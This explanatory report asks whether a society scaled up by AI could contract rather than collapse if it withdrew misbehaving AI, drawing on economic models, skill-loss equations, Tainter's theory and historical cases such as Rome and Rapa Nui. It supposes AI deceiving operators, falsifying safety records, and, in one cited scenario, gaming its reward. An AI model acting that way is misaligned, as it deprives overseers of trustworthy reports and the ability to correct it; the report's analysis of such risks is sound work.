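# Could a society scaled up by AI survive having to give it up?

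## What is being asked, and what would count as collapse

Companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the work that keeps society going, such as writing software, scheduling deliveries and reading medical scans. If AI becomes much more capable, a society might use it to grow larger and faster than its people could manage by themselves. It might then discover that the AI misbehaves, for instance by deceiving its operators, and decide to stop using it. Withdrawal means deliberately taking the AI out of use in this way. The question is whether the society would then settle at a smaller size that still works or fall apart.

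No one has observed a society give up AI after scaling up with it, so the evidence comes from societies that lost other things they relied on, studies of fading skills, economic models and a few small withdrawals of AI. Most researchers who raise the possibility do so only in passing, so this report sets out the argument in full before assessing it.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. AI raises a society's scale beyond what people with simpler tools could run.
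2. While AI does the work, people lose the ability to do it.
3. The AI misbehaves in a way that forces its removal faster than people can rebuild that ability.
4. The society cannot shrink smoothly to a size that people can run.

Therefore the society collapses. The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold, and evidence could knock out any of them.

Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, provide a way of writing down the claim about scale. (The title borrows a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They divide production into hardware, which performs physical action, and software, which is the information that directs it. People contribute hN units of thinking, where N is the population and h its average skill. Computers contribute ψχK, where χK is the volume of computing and ψ the efficiency of the algorithms. Once machines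 can do every mental task, output is

Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK)),

where αK is the physical work of machines and A the level of technology. Investment can multiply computing much faster than a population grows, so people's share of the thinking shrinks towards zero. Suppose computers come to do 99 units in every 100. Withdrawing them leaves the same factories and trucks with a hundredth of the direction they had before, and since Growiec and Prettner treat hardware and software as complements, idle trucks cannot make up for the missing direction.

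A society doesn't need everything it produces, though. It could multiply its advertising and financial trading a hundredfold and then lose all of it without anybody going hungry. Survival depends on the essential load, which is the work a society must do each day to keep food, water, power, health care and public order going. Fallback capacity is the share of that load that people and simpler tools could carry without the AI. If measurements showed that fallback capacity stayed close to the whole essential load, the claim about scale would be wrong, however large the economy had grown.

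The claim that people lose their abilities has more work behind it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word "enfeeblement" for the erosion of human ability through overdependence, and describes how each decision to rely on AI makes acting without it slightly harder. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned a similar idea into equations. They let H stand for human ability and D for the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both running from 0 to 1:

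dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term describes learning. People improve only through the tasks they still do, and they improve faster if they already know something. The second term describes forgetting, which speeds up with delegation. The constant ε, set at 0.01, represents what a complete beginner can learn from teaching. In a companion equation, delegation rises when the AI outperforms people and when other people are delegating. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate β from studies of students, endoscopists, satellite navigation users and airline pilots.

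In their simulations, human ability fell suddenly. It stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability was below 0.80 of an expert's, dropped most steeply at about 0.85, and was down to 0.16 when the AI reached 0.90. By their measure, which compares AI and human scores on exams and coding tests, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 by March 2023. Either a broad loss of skill has been under way since then, or test scores are a poor measure of AI's ability to replace people at work. The second explanation seems likelier, and it makes the exact threshold hard to trust even if the general shape is right.

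In the same simulations, people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI kept 92% more ability than people in the baseline run. Occasional AI failures also helped, because they forced people to practise. So the claim about lost ability would fail if societies kept up such practice, or if the skills behind the essential load faded slowly, as pilots' manual flying skills seem to.

The claim about timing is harder to pin down, because it compares two speeds. Park and colleagues describe a complete loss of ability as practically irreversible, with a recovery time of roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. But their own equation implies a faster recovery. With the AI gone, D is zero, and ability climbs from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α, because relearning speeds up as skill returns. The actual time depends on the learning rate α. Their fitted value comes from school mathematics scores in 15 countries,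 so it is a poor guide to how fast a grid operator can retrain in an emergency.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most mental work.) Past this threshold, rebuilding human expertise takes large, sustained spending and has to compete with AI systems already doing the job, so institutions have good reason not to pay for it. This plausibly explains why nobody would rebuild the skills before AI was withdrawn. It does not show that people would be unable to rebuild them afterwards, when rebuilding would no longer have to compete with AI.

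A society can also gain time. Operators might remove the AI in stages if the misbehaviour is mild enough, though waiting has drawbacks. Or people might live for a while on their reserve, meaning stocks, savings and work that can wait. If staged removal or a large reserve gave people longer than retraining takes, removal would no longer happen faster than rebuilding.

The remaining claim, that a society cannot shrink smoothly, is the most important to the argument and the least supported in writing about AI. Some activities scale down easily. An airport with half its controllers can handle roughly half its flights, but a waterworks that loses the only system able to control its chlorine dosing may have to stop altogether. It would count against the claim if historians showed that societies have given up much of their organisation and still fed people, or if economists found a high elasticity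 of substitution between AI and other inputs, meaning that one can easily replace the other.

### How much AI goes out of use

"Withdrawing AI" can mean anything from retiring one product to switching off data centres around the world. Each case leaves different means of doing the work that AI did.

| What goes out of use | What can still do the work | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The same company's other models, and its rivals' | How quickly users can switch |
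| One company's models | Rival companies' models | Whether rivals have enough spare computing |
| All frontier models (the most capable of their time) | Older or weaker AI, ordinary software, people | How much of the essential load weaker AI can carry |
| All large-scale AI computing | People, ordinary software, small models on local machines | How much people can do almost unaided |

Only a shutdown of all large-scale AI computing fits the argument's premises, because only then would people have to take back nearly all the work. In narrower withdrawals, another AI takes over the work, so human skill matters much less. A hospital whose staff have forgotten how to schedule operations might be helpless without AI but barely notice a change of supplier. If every frontier model were withdrawn at once, and somebody had kept older systems working, the society would fall back on the AI of some years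 earlier and perhaps shrink to the size that AI could support.

A substitute is useful only if it does not share the fault. Two companies that train their models in similar ways may produce the same flaw, so a withdrawal that began with one model could spread to all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that fallback capacity has to be independent enough of the failure. Extra copies of the hazardous system can look like redundancy while making that system harder to stop.

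They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. By the time operators switch off a model, other software and people may have acted on its outputs, and parts of the process may carry on without it. Both are reasons to expect wider withdrawals than the original fault would suggest. An official who cannot tell which systems a fault has reached has some reason to switch off more of them, and each system switched off can no longer substitute for the others.

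### Collapse and contraction

Here, collapse means a rapid, large and lasting loss of a society's organisation in which food, water, power, health care or public order fail for many people. Contraction means a fall in scale and output during which those essential functions continue for most people. A contraction can still be miserable, since people may lose their jobs, their savings and most of what they enjoyed.

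Other writers define collapse differently. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter uses the word for a rapid loss of political and social complexity, whether or not many people die. Sienicki and Sienicki use it for a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain contemporary global civilisation. They set no numerical threshold, and they treat the length of a collapse separately from the chance of recovery, since a society might stay reduced for centuries and still be able to rebuild. A world that lost most of its advanced industry for generations while feeding everybody could count as collapsed under their definition, but under the one used here it would have contracted.

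Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things, such as political order, deaths and technical capability. These often get worse together in a disaster, but one can get worse without the others.

An imaginary island state of eight million people runs its ports, power stations, tax office and clinics with AI. Inspectors find that the systems have been falsifying safety records, and the government shuts them all down over a weekend. Tax revenue stops, the army goes unpaid, and by spring the state has broken into six districts, each with its own police and currency. The island never makes its own microchips again. But the districts run the pumps and bakeries by hand, doctors go back to paper records, and deaths for the year are 1% above normal.

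A political historian would call this a collapse, because the state no longer exists. A doctor would see a hard year in the death register, and an engineer would see the permanent loss of an industry. By the definition used here, the island contracted rather than collapsed, because food, water, care and local policing still reached most people. It would have counted as a collapse if the clinics had run out of insulin, even if the national government had survived.

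Besides survival and civilisational capacity, Sienicki and Sienicki consider human agency, meaning people's practical influence over where their society is going. Withdrawing misbehaving AI could lower capacity and raise agency at the same time. Counting only lost output and deaths would miss the gain in agency, which is a large part of the reason for withdrawing the AI.

### Who has made the argument

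The idea is much older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagines a country that has destroyed its machines. It includes the treatise that set off the revolution against them, whose fictional author concedes that people stripped of all machinery would be extinct in six weeks. The author therefore wants to destroy only the machines people can spare, and to do it soon, because delay will increase the suffering.

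In the chapter *The Colleges of Unreason*, the country then fell into deep misery, and a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists is said to have halved the population. The victors wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the books on mechanics. Yet when the narrator arrives some five hundred years later, the country has universities and an art school, and its people have grown used to the change. The death toll was catastrophic, and the victors deliberately reduced technical capability, but an organised society survived. It also kept some of its simpler machines, so Butler's story does not test the six-week prediction.

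Butler blames a war over the withdrawal for halving the population, and doesn't mention famine. Dependence could cause a similar conflict outside fiction. When many people rely on a system, switching it off harms them, so they have a reason to resist. Governments already face this with banks that are "too big to fail". A minister who says "we can always unplug it" assumes that everyone agrees, but people whose wages or medicines depend on the system may not.

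E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) comes closer to the modern argument. People live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds them, clothes them and carries their conversations. The Machine wears out rather than being withdrawn. Specialists know their own duties, but nobody understands the whole system. Before the trouble starts, the authorities abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface. The first faults are small, such as a noise in the music and a smell in the bath water, and people get used to them. Then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. Communications fail, then light and air, and the inhabitants die in the tunnels while a few exiles live on above ground.

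The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson argues that the people in Forster's story are destroyed by their adaptation to "a narrow and unreliable niche", not by adaptation itself. That seems right, and it bears on AI. Forster's city had survived for generations while relying on the Machine. The danger came from scrapping the respirators and from depending on a repair system that was itself part of the Machine.

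The recent versions are shorter and offer little evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security policy proposal, describes a cycle in which AI-run operations set a pace that only more AI can match. In its later stage, which the paper calls "irreversible entanglement", essential infrastructure and markets "cannot be disentangled from AI without risking collapse", and people no longer have the skills to take charge again. The paper compares this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs.

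The comparison with power grids supports less than Hendrycks and colleagues want it to. Grids do fail, sometimes across whole countries, and engineers restart them. Immense costs would also be consistent with a contraction rather than a collapse. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly worry that shutting AI off will become so costly that nobody does it, and that people will gradually lose control of their economy. A society that could survive a withdrawal might still lose control in this way if it overestimated the cost.

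Growiec and Prettner list five ways a fully automated economy could go wrong after AI has taken over its main decisions. In the last, the AI stops working of its own accord. It might have found a way to give itself unlimited reward without doing its job, or it might switch itself off because it expects a future it rates as worse than nothing. By then people no longer understand the technology, and AI-built factories that they cannot operate have replaced the machines that they could. This is worse than trucks standing idle because nothing directs them, since the physical equipment becomes useless too. People would have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly from a primitive state and amid violent conflict.

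Growiec and Prettner write that this "may or may not" threaten humanity's long-term future, depending on the state of the world when the AI stops. They give a formula for how the probability of human survival changes over time for each of their other four failure modes, but not for this one. Their scenario also assumes the widest possible loss, with no second AI and no older machinery in reserve, so it is of little use for judging a society that has kept either.

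Sienicki and Sienicki are the least fatalistic. They accept that an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to stop a system may still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. But they call this outcome "not inevitable", since independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over can all make an interruption less harmful. They do not estimate by how much. Their expression for a society's capacity to intervene lists six factors, including dependence and independent fallback, but gives no scale for any of them and no rule for combining them. For any delegation to AI, they ask whether people could reverse it in practice, whatever their formal right to do so. A hospital could find out by running a ward for a day without the system, but a whole economy would have to rely on less direct evidence.

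## Tainter's theory: complexity with diminishing returns

Historians have some indirect evidence from societies that permanently lost their organisation. Several recent models of collapse start from Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter wanted one explanation for the collapse of Rome, the Maya and the much smaller Chacoan society of the American Southwest. He looked for it in economics rather than in invasions, droughts or bad rulers.

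Complexity here means the number of specialised parts, roles and levels of control in a society, together with the work of coordinating them. Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A level counts as established if it has lasted more than one or two generations, and the loss is rapid if it takes no more than a few decades. The fall of the Carolingian Empire in the early Middle Ages doesn't count as a collapse, because the empire never became established. Below, "political collapse" means collapse as Tainter defines it.

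### Why complexity gets more expensive

The theory makes four claims. Societies are problem-solving organisations, and they often solve problems by adding complexity, such as a new office or a bigger army. Complexity takes energy to maintain, which before fossil fuels mostly meant human labour. A more complex society needs more resources per person. Beyond some point, investment in complexity has diminishing marginal returns, so each further unit of investment yields less than the one before.

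Returns diminish because people try the easiest solutions first. A valley short of water might begin with a ditch from the nearest stream, which takes a few weeks to dig and waters most of the fields. As the population grows, the valley needs a dam, then officials to share out the water, then tax collectors to pay the officials and soldiers to guard the dam. Each addition solves a real problem, but the later ones take more resources and mostly keep the harvest where it was. In Tainter's modern example, world food production rose by 34% between 1951 and 1966, while spending on tractors rose by 63%, on nitrate fertilisers by 146% and on pesticides by 300%.

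As a society becomes more complex, the benefits rise steeply at first, then level off, peak and fall. Beyond the peak, the society maintains a high level of complexity for benefits it could have had at a much lower one. Even before the peak, it uses up its reserves on routine upkeep and can no longer absorb a large shock. Peasants and landowners notice that they are paying more tax for worse roads and weaker defence, and some stop cooperating or try to break away.

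Tainter therefore sees political collapse as a reasonable response to high costs. In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, he calls it "a rational, economizing process that may well benefit much of the population". He makes an exception for people who can't produce their own food. In an industrial society that is almost everybody, and Tainter expects a collapse there to cause "overwhelming loss of life". So collapse might benefit farmers, but a society scaled up with AI would have few of them.

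Societies that supposedly fell to invasions or earthquakes had usually survived earlier ones, as the collapse researcher Sabin Roman (2023) points out in *Theories and Models*. Unlike simpler accounts, Tainter's theory explains why the later ones were harder to survive: these societies had more in reserve the first time. Rome recovered from major defeats by Hannibal in the third century BC, but a loss at Hadrianople in AD 378 weakened it badly, even though that loss was smaller relative to the state's size and wealth.

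Why a society would not stop at the most profitable level of complexity is less clear. Tainter replies that new problems keep arriving, and that crowded farming societies have to organise further because they can't scatter to find food as hunter-gatherers can. An anonymous reviewer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Your Book Review*, considers this answer weak and calls it the book's greatest flaw. The reviewer separates complexity that a society can reverse from complexity that it can't. A state can give up a province or close a laboratory, but it has much more trouble withdrawing benefits that people have come to expect or undoing a long contest between tax collectors and tax avoiders. This distinction matters for AI because a society that has to shrink needs to know which of its commitments it can drop.

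### Rome's coins and taxes

Rome is Tainter's best-documented case. It grew by conquering other peoples and taking their stored wealth. After seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, the Romans stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey raised it to 340 million after conquering Syria in 63 BC. But Rome could loot each treasury only once, and it then had to govern and garrison its provinces for centuries. When Augustus ended the policy of expansion, the state had to fund itself mainly from each year's harvest.

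Emperors who ran short of money put less silver in their coins. The denarius, the standard silver coin, averaged 92% silver under Nero (AD 54–68), 76% under Marcus Aurelius (161–180) and 58% under Septimius Severus (193–211). By the 260s a newer coin, the antoninianus, contained less than 5%. Over roughly the same period, a legionary's yearly pay rose from 225 denarii under Augustus to 750 by AD 235.

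These figures are weaker evidence of rising costs than they look. Septimius Severus paid his soldiers 400 denarii at 58% silver, which contained about as much silver as the 225 nearly pure coins Augustus had paid. Up to that point, the pay rises had mostly made up for the debasement. The link to inflation is also doubtful. Butcher's *Debasement and the decline of Rome* places the main period of debasement between 194 and 270, while the best evidence for rapid price rises comes from 274–275 and the years before 301. A shortage of silver may also have caused the debasement. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) notes that Tainter's book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. An emperor with less silver to mint might have debased the coinage even if his administration cost little.

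The later evidence on taxes and land supports Tainter better. The army grew from about 300,000 men before 235 to 650,000 by the end of the fourth century, and the bureaucracy may have doubled under Diocletian (284–305). Farmers who owned their land owed about a third of their crops in tax, even in bad years. In some provinces under Valens (364–378), between a third and a half of the arable land lay abandoned, and people at the time blamed taxes. Some of Rome's subjects welcomed the invaders. The Germanic kingdoms that replaced the western empire fought off later attackers with smaller and cheaper governments.

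That is roughly what we would expect if the empire had become a bad bargain for those who paid for it, but it is not a measurement of falling returns. Tainter acknowledges that none of the ancient societies kept records good enough for a quantitative test, and he uses Rome only to see whether the theory helps make sense of a known case.

### New energy and new knowledge

A society can postpone the decline by finding a new source of energy. Rome did this through conquest, and industrial societies have done it with coal and oil. The new supply raises the benefits of complexity for a time, and the society expands to use it. Once the easy gains run out, returns diminish again, and the society is left with more complexity and larger commitments to maintain.

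After the loot ran out, Rome still had to look after the people and places it had conquered, although it had several centuries to adjust. AI could similarly help a society expand by making coordination easier. If the society then lost the AI, it would still have to look after the people and places it had added with the AI's help.

Invention can also raise the returns on complexity, but research may have diminishing returns too. Tainter cites records from 17 laboratories between 1950 and 1960, in which spending had to grow by 450% for research activity to double. He also cites the economist F. M. Scherer, who observed that if research spending had to keep growing by 4–5% a year to raise productivity by 2%, everybody would eventually have to be a scientist. There is similar evidence from patents. In a survey of 50 countries that Tainter uses and Astral Codex Ten quotes, inventions per scientist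 and engineer fell almost everywhere between the late 1960s and the late 1970s.

All this evidence is old, and some of it is crude. A patent count gives a better bottle cap the same weight as a new antibiotic, and it falls if companies keep more inventions secret. The laboratory records measure research activity, not useful results. The evidence makes it plausible that discoveries were getting more expensive, but it doesn't show by how much or whether the trend had to continue.

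AI changes Scherer's calculation, because the extra scientists no longer have to be people. A country can build computers much faster than it can raise and educate researchers. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 suggest that some kinds of answer now take far less effort to find, which would shift the research curve upwards, but they don't show that returns to research have stopped diminishing. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, since a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build a factory or wait for a clinical trial. Even a major theorem can do nothing for the supply of food or clean water for decades.

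AI would be easier to give up in research than in day-to-day coordination. Astral Codex Ten observes that a society that closes a laboratory can keep using its discoveries. Similarly, if AI finds a better way to make insulin, chemists can keep using that method after AI is withdrawn, provided they understand it and still have the equipment. An AI that schedules insulin deliveries leaves nothing comparable behind. Losing AI would therefore slow the growth of knowledge without erasing what was already known, but coordination would begin to suffer immediately.

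### A worked example

A small calculation shows what the theory implies about withdrawal. Let C be the amount of complexity in a society. Suppose that it brings a yearly benefit of 10√C and costs 1 per unit to maintain. What remains for people to live on is

net benefit = 10√C − C.

One more unit of complexity adds about 5/√C to the benefit and 1 to the cost. Adding complexity is worthwhile as long as the added benefit exceeds the added cost, so the best level is C = 25. The benefit is then 50 and the cost is 25, which leaves people with 25.

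Suppose AI halves the cost of each unit of complexity. The level with the highest net benefit rises to C = 100, where the benefit is 100, the cost is 50 and the net benefit is 50. If the society loses the AI, the unit cost returns to 1. A society that stays at C = 100 then spends everything it produces on maintaining itself, leaving a net benefit of zero. If it shrinks to C = 25, its net benefit returns to 25.

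So the curve alone predicts that the society will shrink to its old level, as it has every reason to do. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025), which applies Tainter's theory to computing, likewise treats simplification as an alternative to collapse and holds that falling returns do not cause collapse by themselves. Giving up AI would end in collapse only if something else kept the society from shrinking to its old level or made it shrink further.

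The calculation also shows where to look for such a reason. The more AI lowers the cost of complexity, the further the society grows and the larger the gap when the AI goes:

| Unit cost with AI | Best level of complexity | Net benefit with AI | Net benefit just after withdrawal | Net benefit after shrinking to C = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 225 | 75 | −75 | 25 |
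| 1/10 | 2,500 | 250 | −2,000 | 25 |

In the bottom row, the yearly shortfall after withdrawal is eight times the surplus of a good year. A society that had saved a year's surplus would use it up in about six and a half weeks if it tried to keep everything running. It would have to close most of its activities almost immediately, and choose the right ones to close. With a unit cost of 1/3, the same savings would last a year.

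Another danger is that the 25 in the last column may no longer be enough to live on. Suppose people need 20 before AI arrives. With AI, the population grows, or moves to places that only elaborate supply lines can reach, and the need rises to 30. The larger society produces 50, which easily covers this. After withdrawal, no level of complexity yields more than 25, so even an orderly government that chose the best level could not keep everyone alive. If the need had stayed at 20, the society could have contracted and still supported everyone.

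The numbers are arbitrary, since nobody has measured a society's complexity on such a scale. The formula is also less pessimistic than Tainter's curve, because its benefits level off but never fall. It still shows why the essential load, fallback capacity and the reserve matter as well as the size of the economy under AI.

### A slow squeeze and a sudden loss

Tainter's societies reach their crisis after generations of rising costs, with empty treasuries and resentful taxpayers. Unlike Rome in the fifth century, a society that withdraws AI might be rich the day before, with full warehouses and a government that people trust. In that respect it would start from a better position.

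A society that had to give up AI would have much less time to adapt than Rome did, however. The Roman state spent about three centuries trying a series of measures, from debasing coins to collecting taxes in grain, while people moved out of cities and landowners took over officials' jobs. Those changes were often miserable, but they let the society adapt piece by piece. Losing AI over a weekend would make thousands of activities more expensive at once, before anyone had worked out which ones to keep.

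Speed also makes a society more likely to overshoot, cutting connections that it needs even at its smaller size. A Roman district that stopped supporting the empire could usually still feed itself. A modern farming region might keep its grain to protect its own people, and the city that relied on the grain might then stop sending fertiliser and tractor parts. Both decisions make sense in the short term, but the region's next harvest would fail even though it had started with plenty of food.

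Avoiding this takes coordination, which the society has just lost. Roman and Palmer (2019), in *Growth and Decline*, modelled the Roman Empire's army and coinage and argued that the policies needed to prevent its decline required a high degree of central control. If that is true of shrinking in general, a government should keep enough staff who can manage a contraction without AI, even if it keeps few who could run the full-sized economy.

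### What could block the way down

*A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2021) turns Tainter's theory into a simulation in which the blockage comes from people's roles. The simulated society has 400 members, who all start as labourers and have random ties to one another. Each round brings good or bad conditions. If output per head falls below what the society needs, it promotes a well-connected labourer to administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but they make the labourers they are tied to slightly more productive.

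The first few promotions help a lot, because each new administrator has many labourers to organise. Later, most labourers already have an administrator, so further promotions reduce output. The resulting shortage triggers another promotion, which deepens it. In the standard version, administrators never go back to labouring, and the process usually ends with 400 administrators and no output.

Schunck and colleagues then let people change roles at random. If at least one person in the society switched per round on average, the runaway process no longer led inevitably to collapse, and the society typically lasted a very long time. Very low rates of switching could make things worse, because at first they mainly created more administrators. In an example with a much higher rate, the society survived with about half the population in administration and output at about half of the stated need.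 A real society could not go on like that indefinitely, but the simulated one can because nobody in it starves.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that promotion is automatic, whereas people return to labouring only by chance. Schunck and colleagues chose this rule partly because Tainter found little historical evidence of societies simplifying themselves to solve their problems. The simulation therefore shows how damaging it would be if a society could not deliberately simplify itself, but it doesn't show that real societies can't. It also lets an administrator become a competent labourer instantly. If AI were withdrawn, willingness to change jobs would not be enough, because a marketing manager who volunteered to run a water plant would need months of training.

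The model by Bardi and colleagues blocks the way back by using something up. In its simplest version, an economy E lives off a stock of resources R that does not renew itself:

dR/dt = −aRE

dE/dt = aRE − bE

The term aRE is production, which needs both resources and an economy to exploit them, and bE is wear and tear. The economy grows while resources are plentiful, peaks, and then shrinks as they run out. It passes through each size twice, once while growing and once while shrinking, but production is lower the second time because less of the resource is left. Systems researchers call this hysteresis, meaning that a system does not retrace its path when conditions are reversed. A fuller version adds pollution and a bureaucracy that draws on the economy, and in it the economy usually shrinks faster than it grew.

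Bardi and colleagues conclude that cutting an oversized bureaucracy won't bring back earlier prosperity. They find similar loops in data on Roman army size and state income, American whaling from 1820 to 1880 and Japanese fishing from 1962 to 2000. This is modest support, because any two quantities will trace a loop if one rises and falls later than the other. The bureaucracy also seems to matter less than resource depletion. In the journal version, *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2019), complexity stands for the size of the whole economy, and the curve still resembles Tainter's.

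How well a society could go back to living without AI would depend on what it had used up by then. In the worked example, C = 25 yields 25 both before and after AI, which assumes that the old way of life is still available. If the society has scrapped its manual switchboards, or if the people who could run them have retired, the same level of complexity will yield less. Human skill would then be the depleted resource. Unlike silver ore, skill can grow back, and in the equations of Park and colleagues it grows faster as it returns. Bardi's loop would then be temporary, and dangerous mainly if the reserve ran out before the skills recovered.

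### Whether one country can collapse alone

Tainter adds that a state can collapse politically only in a power vacuum, because otherwise a rival will take over its land and people, as Byzantium's rivals did whenever it weakened. States of similar strength also push each other to keep up their complexity, even when it is no longer worthwhile, because any state that simplified alone would risk being conquered. Tainter argues that this is why the Maya cities collapsed at about the same time as one another, as did the Mycenaean states of Greece. He concludes that no nation can collapse alone today, because every country has powerful neighbours, and that any future collapse will be global.

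Astral Codex Ten points out that the Soviet Union is an awkward case for this claim. It broke up in 1991, three years after the book came out, and no rival power absorbed it. Tainter could answer that its republics already had governments, so much of the organisation survived. But that makes it hard to say what would count against the prediction. It seems reasonable to make the more cautious claim that strong neighbours make a complete loss of government less likely, because they can step in with money, administrators or troops.

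A country that withdrew its AI while its rivals kept theirs could import food, medicines and expert help from economies still running at full scale. It could lose its independence without collapsing, as collapse is defined here. But the fear of losing its independence might stop its government from withdrawing dangerous AI. If every country withdrew AI together, none would gain a military advantage over the others, but no economy would still be running at full scale to help the others.

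## What archaeologists dispute in the theory of collapse

Tainter's theory predicts that an overextended society will lose much of its organisation, but it doesn't predict how many people will survive. Many archaeologists think popular writers have exaggerated the death and suffering in past collapses. They most often criticise Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), a bestseller that presents several past societies as warnings against overusing the environment. If these archaeologists are right, people have often lost their rulers and cities and gone on feeding themselves, which would count against the claim that a society can't shrink without disaster.

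### Who collapsed with the Classic Maya

*Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection of essays edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, argues that resilience is a more common theme in human history than collapse. The Maya of Mexico and Central America are one of its main cases. From about AD 800, drought and poorer soils strained several Maya regions, and by 1000 the kings who had ruled as divine figures had lost most of their power. Yet Maya society continued, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

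*What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* (Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, 2024) points out that both sides of the dispute accept that the kings fell. One side calls this a collapse and cites the loss of population. The other replies that a class of warring rulers collapsed while everybody else adapted. Tainter's definition covers only political organisation, so he can accept the second account and still call it a collapse. The objection therefore does not refute his theory, but it does mean that the fall of a government does not imply mass death.

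Steel and colleagues would reserve the word "collapse" for a loss of society's collective capacity to meet most people's basic needs, which is close to the definition used here. On that view, Maya society collapsed if its population fell because people starved or died in wars, but it adapted if they moved away in search of better opportunities. It is hard to tell from an empty city which of these happened.

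But people sometimes move because they are starving. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* (2026) describes a famine that drove an entire society from its homes. Descendants survived elsewhere, but the move was not a gentle adjustment. The residents of one community, Cowboy Wash, left most of their belongings behind. At Castle Rock Pueblo, at least 40 people died in the battle that ended the village. At Sand Canyon Pueblo, many residents burned their houses before leaving, while some of the old and infirm stayed and lived by scavenging and hunting.

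Early farmers in northern France, who had no empire to lose, seem to have fared even worse. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) reports a population collapse there, and pollen shows that forest grew back between about 2900 and 2500 BC, probably because people had abandoned their fields. Being able to grow food evidently doesn't protect people from every disaster.

The argument between the two camps has sometimes been bitter. Diamond reviewed *Questioning Collapse* in *Nature* and alleged serious factual errors. Twelve of the book's contributors replied in *Requesting Full Disclosure and Correction of Factual Errors* (McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues, 2010) that the piece only posed as an impartial review. The anthropology blog Savage Minds (2010) found the book's criticism of Diamond compelling but thought the book did a poor job of reaching his readers.

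Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers work. R. K. Faulseit, in *Resilience and Revitalization After Collapse*, contrasts scholars who look for patterns across many societies with those who study one society's culture closely. The first group tends to see collapse, and the second resilience. Sharratt (2023), reviewing research on the aftermath of political collapse in the Americas, warns that although the evidence contradicts stories of whole peoples disappearing, too much emphasis on continuity hides how varied and changeable life became afterwards.

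### The crash that may not have happened on Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is Diamond's most famous example. In the popular account, about 15,000 islanders cut down their forests, ran short of food and turned to war and cannibalism. By this account, the population crashed in the 1600s, and the first Europeans to arrive, in 1722, found perhaps 1,500 to 3,000 people.

Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested this account with DNA from the remains of 15 islanders in a Paris museum. Most had probably lived in the 1700s or 1800s, late enough for their genomes to carry traces of a crash in the 1600s. After a population shrinks sharply, later generations share more of their DNA because they descend from fewer people. The researchers used these patterns to estimate how the breeding population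 had changed over 100 generations. They found a low point around the time people settled the island, followed by steady growth.

A curve like this could fit more than one history, so the team also simulated populations with two contractions, one for the small group of original settlers and one for the supposed crash. The simulations matched the real genomes best when the second contraction didn't happen, and poorly when it left half the population or less. This is strong evidence against a loss of 80–90%, though a loss of a fifth might have gone undetected. The method also measures relative changes in the breeding population, so it can't show how many people lived on the island.

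Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, approached the same question by estimating how many people the island's food could support. The islanders grew sweet potatoes among broken rocks, which kept the soil moist and added nutrients. The researchers trained a computer program to recognise these rock gardens in satellite images using infrared readings, which vary with moisture and minerals. They found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, whereas an earlier satellite survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1. They calculated that this area could have fed at most 3,901 people, compared with about 16,000 in earlier work. Their average estimate was about 2,000, or 3,000 with seafood and other crops added, which matches what European visitors reported.

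That match depends on an apparent unit error. The gardens cover 0.76 square kilometres, which is 76 hectares, but the population calculation uses 760. With 76 hectares, the same yields would feed at most about 390 people. Most of the 3,000 islanders would then have lived on other food, and the area of the gardens would be a poor guide to how large the population could have been. Modern building and ploughing may also have destroyed some gardens. The survey still casts doubt on the earlier, much larger estimate of garden area, but the genomes are far better evidence against a crash.

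There is some evidence of smaller declines. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 sites as a rough record of human activity. They identified declines between 1450 and 1550, between 1722 and 1774, and in the nineteenth century, and linked them to climate changes that reduced the food available per person. A moderate fall in population around 1500 could be consistent with both the radiocarbon dates and the genomes.

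The best-documented catastrophe on Rapa Nui came from outside the island. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, and after a smallpox outbreak only about 110 people remained. The islanders had coped with losing their forest, but they had no defence against armed raiders or a new disease.

Historians have also had to revise accounts of collapse in Sri Lanka, where colonial officials blamed foreign invasions for the end of the great cities of Anuradhapura and Polonnaruva. *From village to state, and back again* (2026) traces this explanation to chronicles written by Buddhist monks and notes that the archaeological evidence for it was weak.

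### Why no single cause is enough

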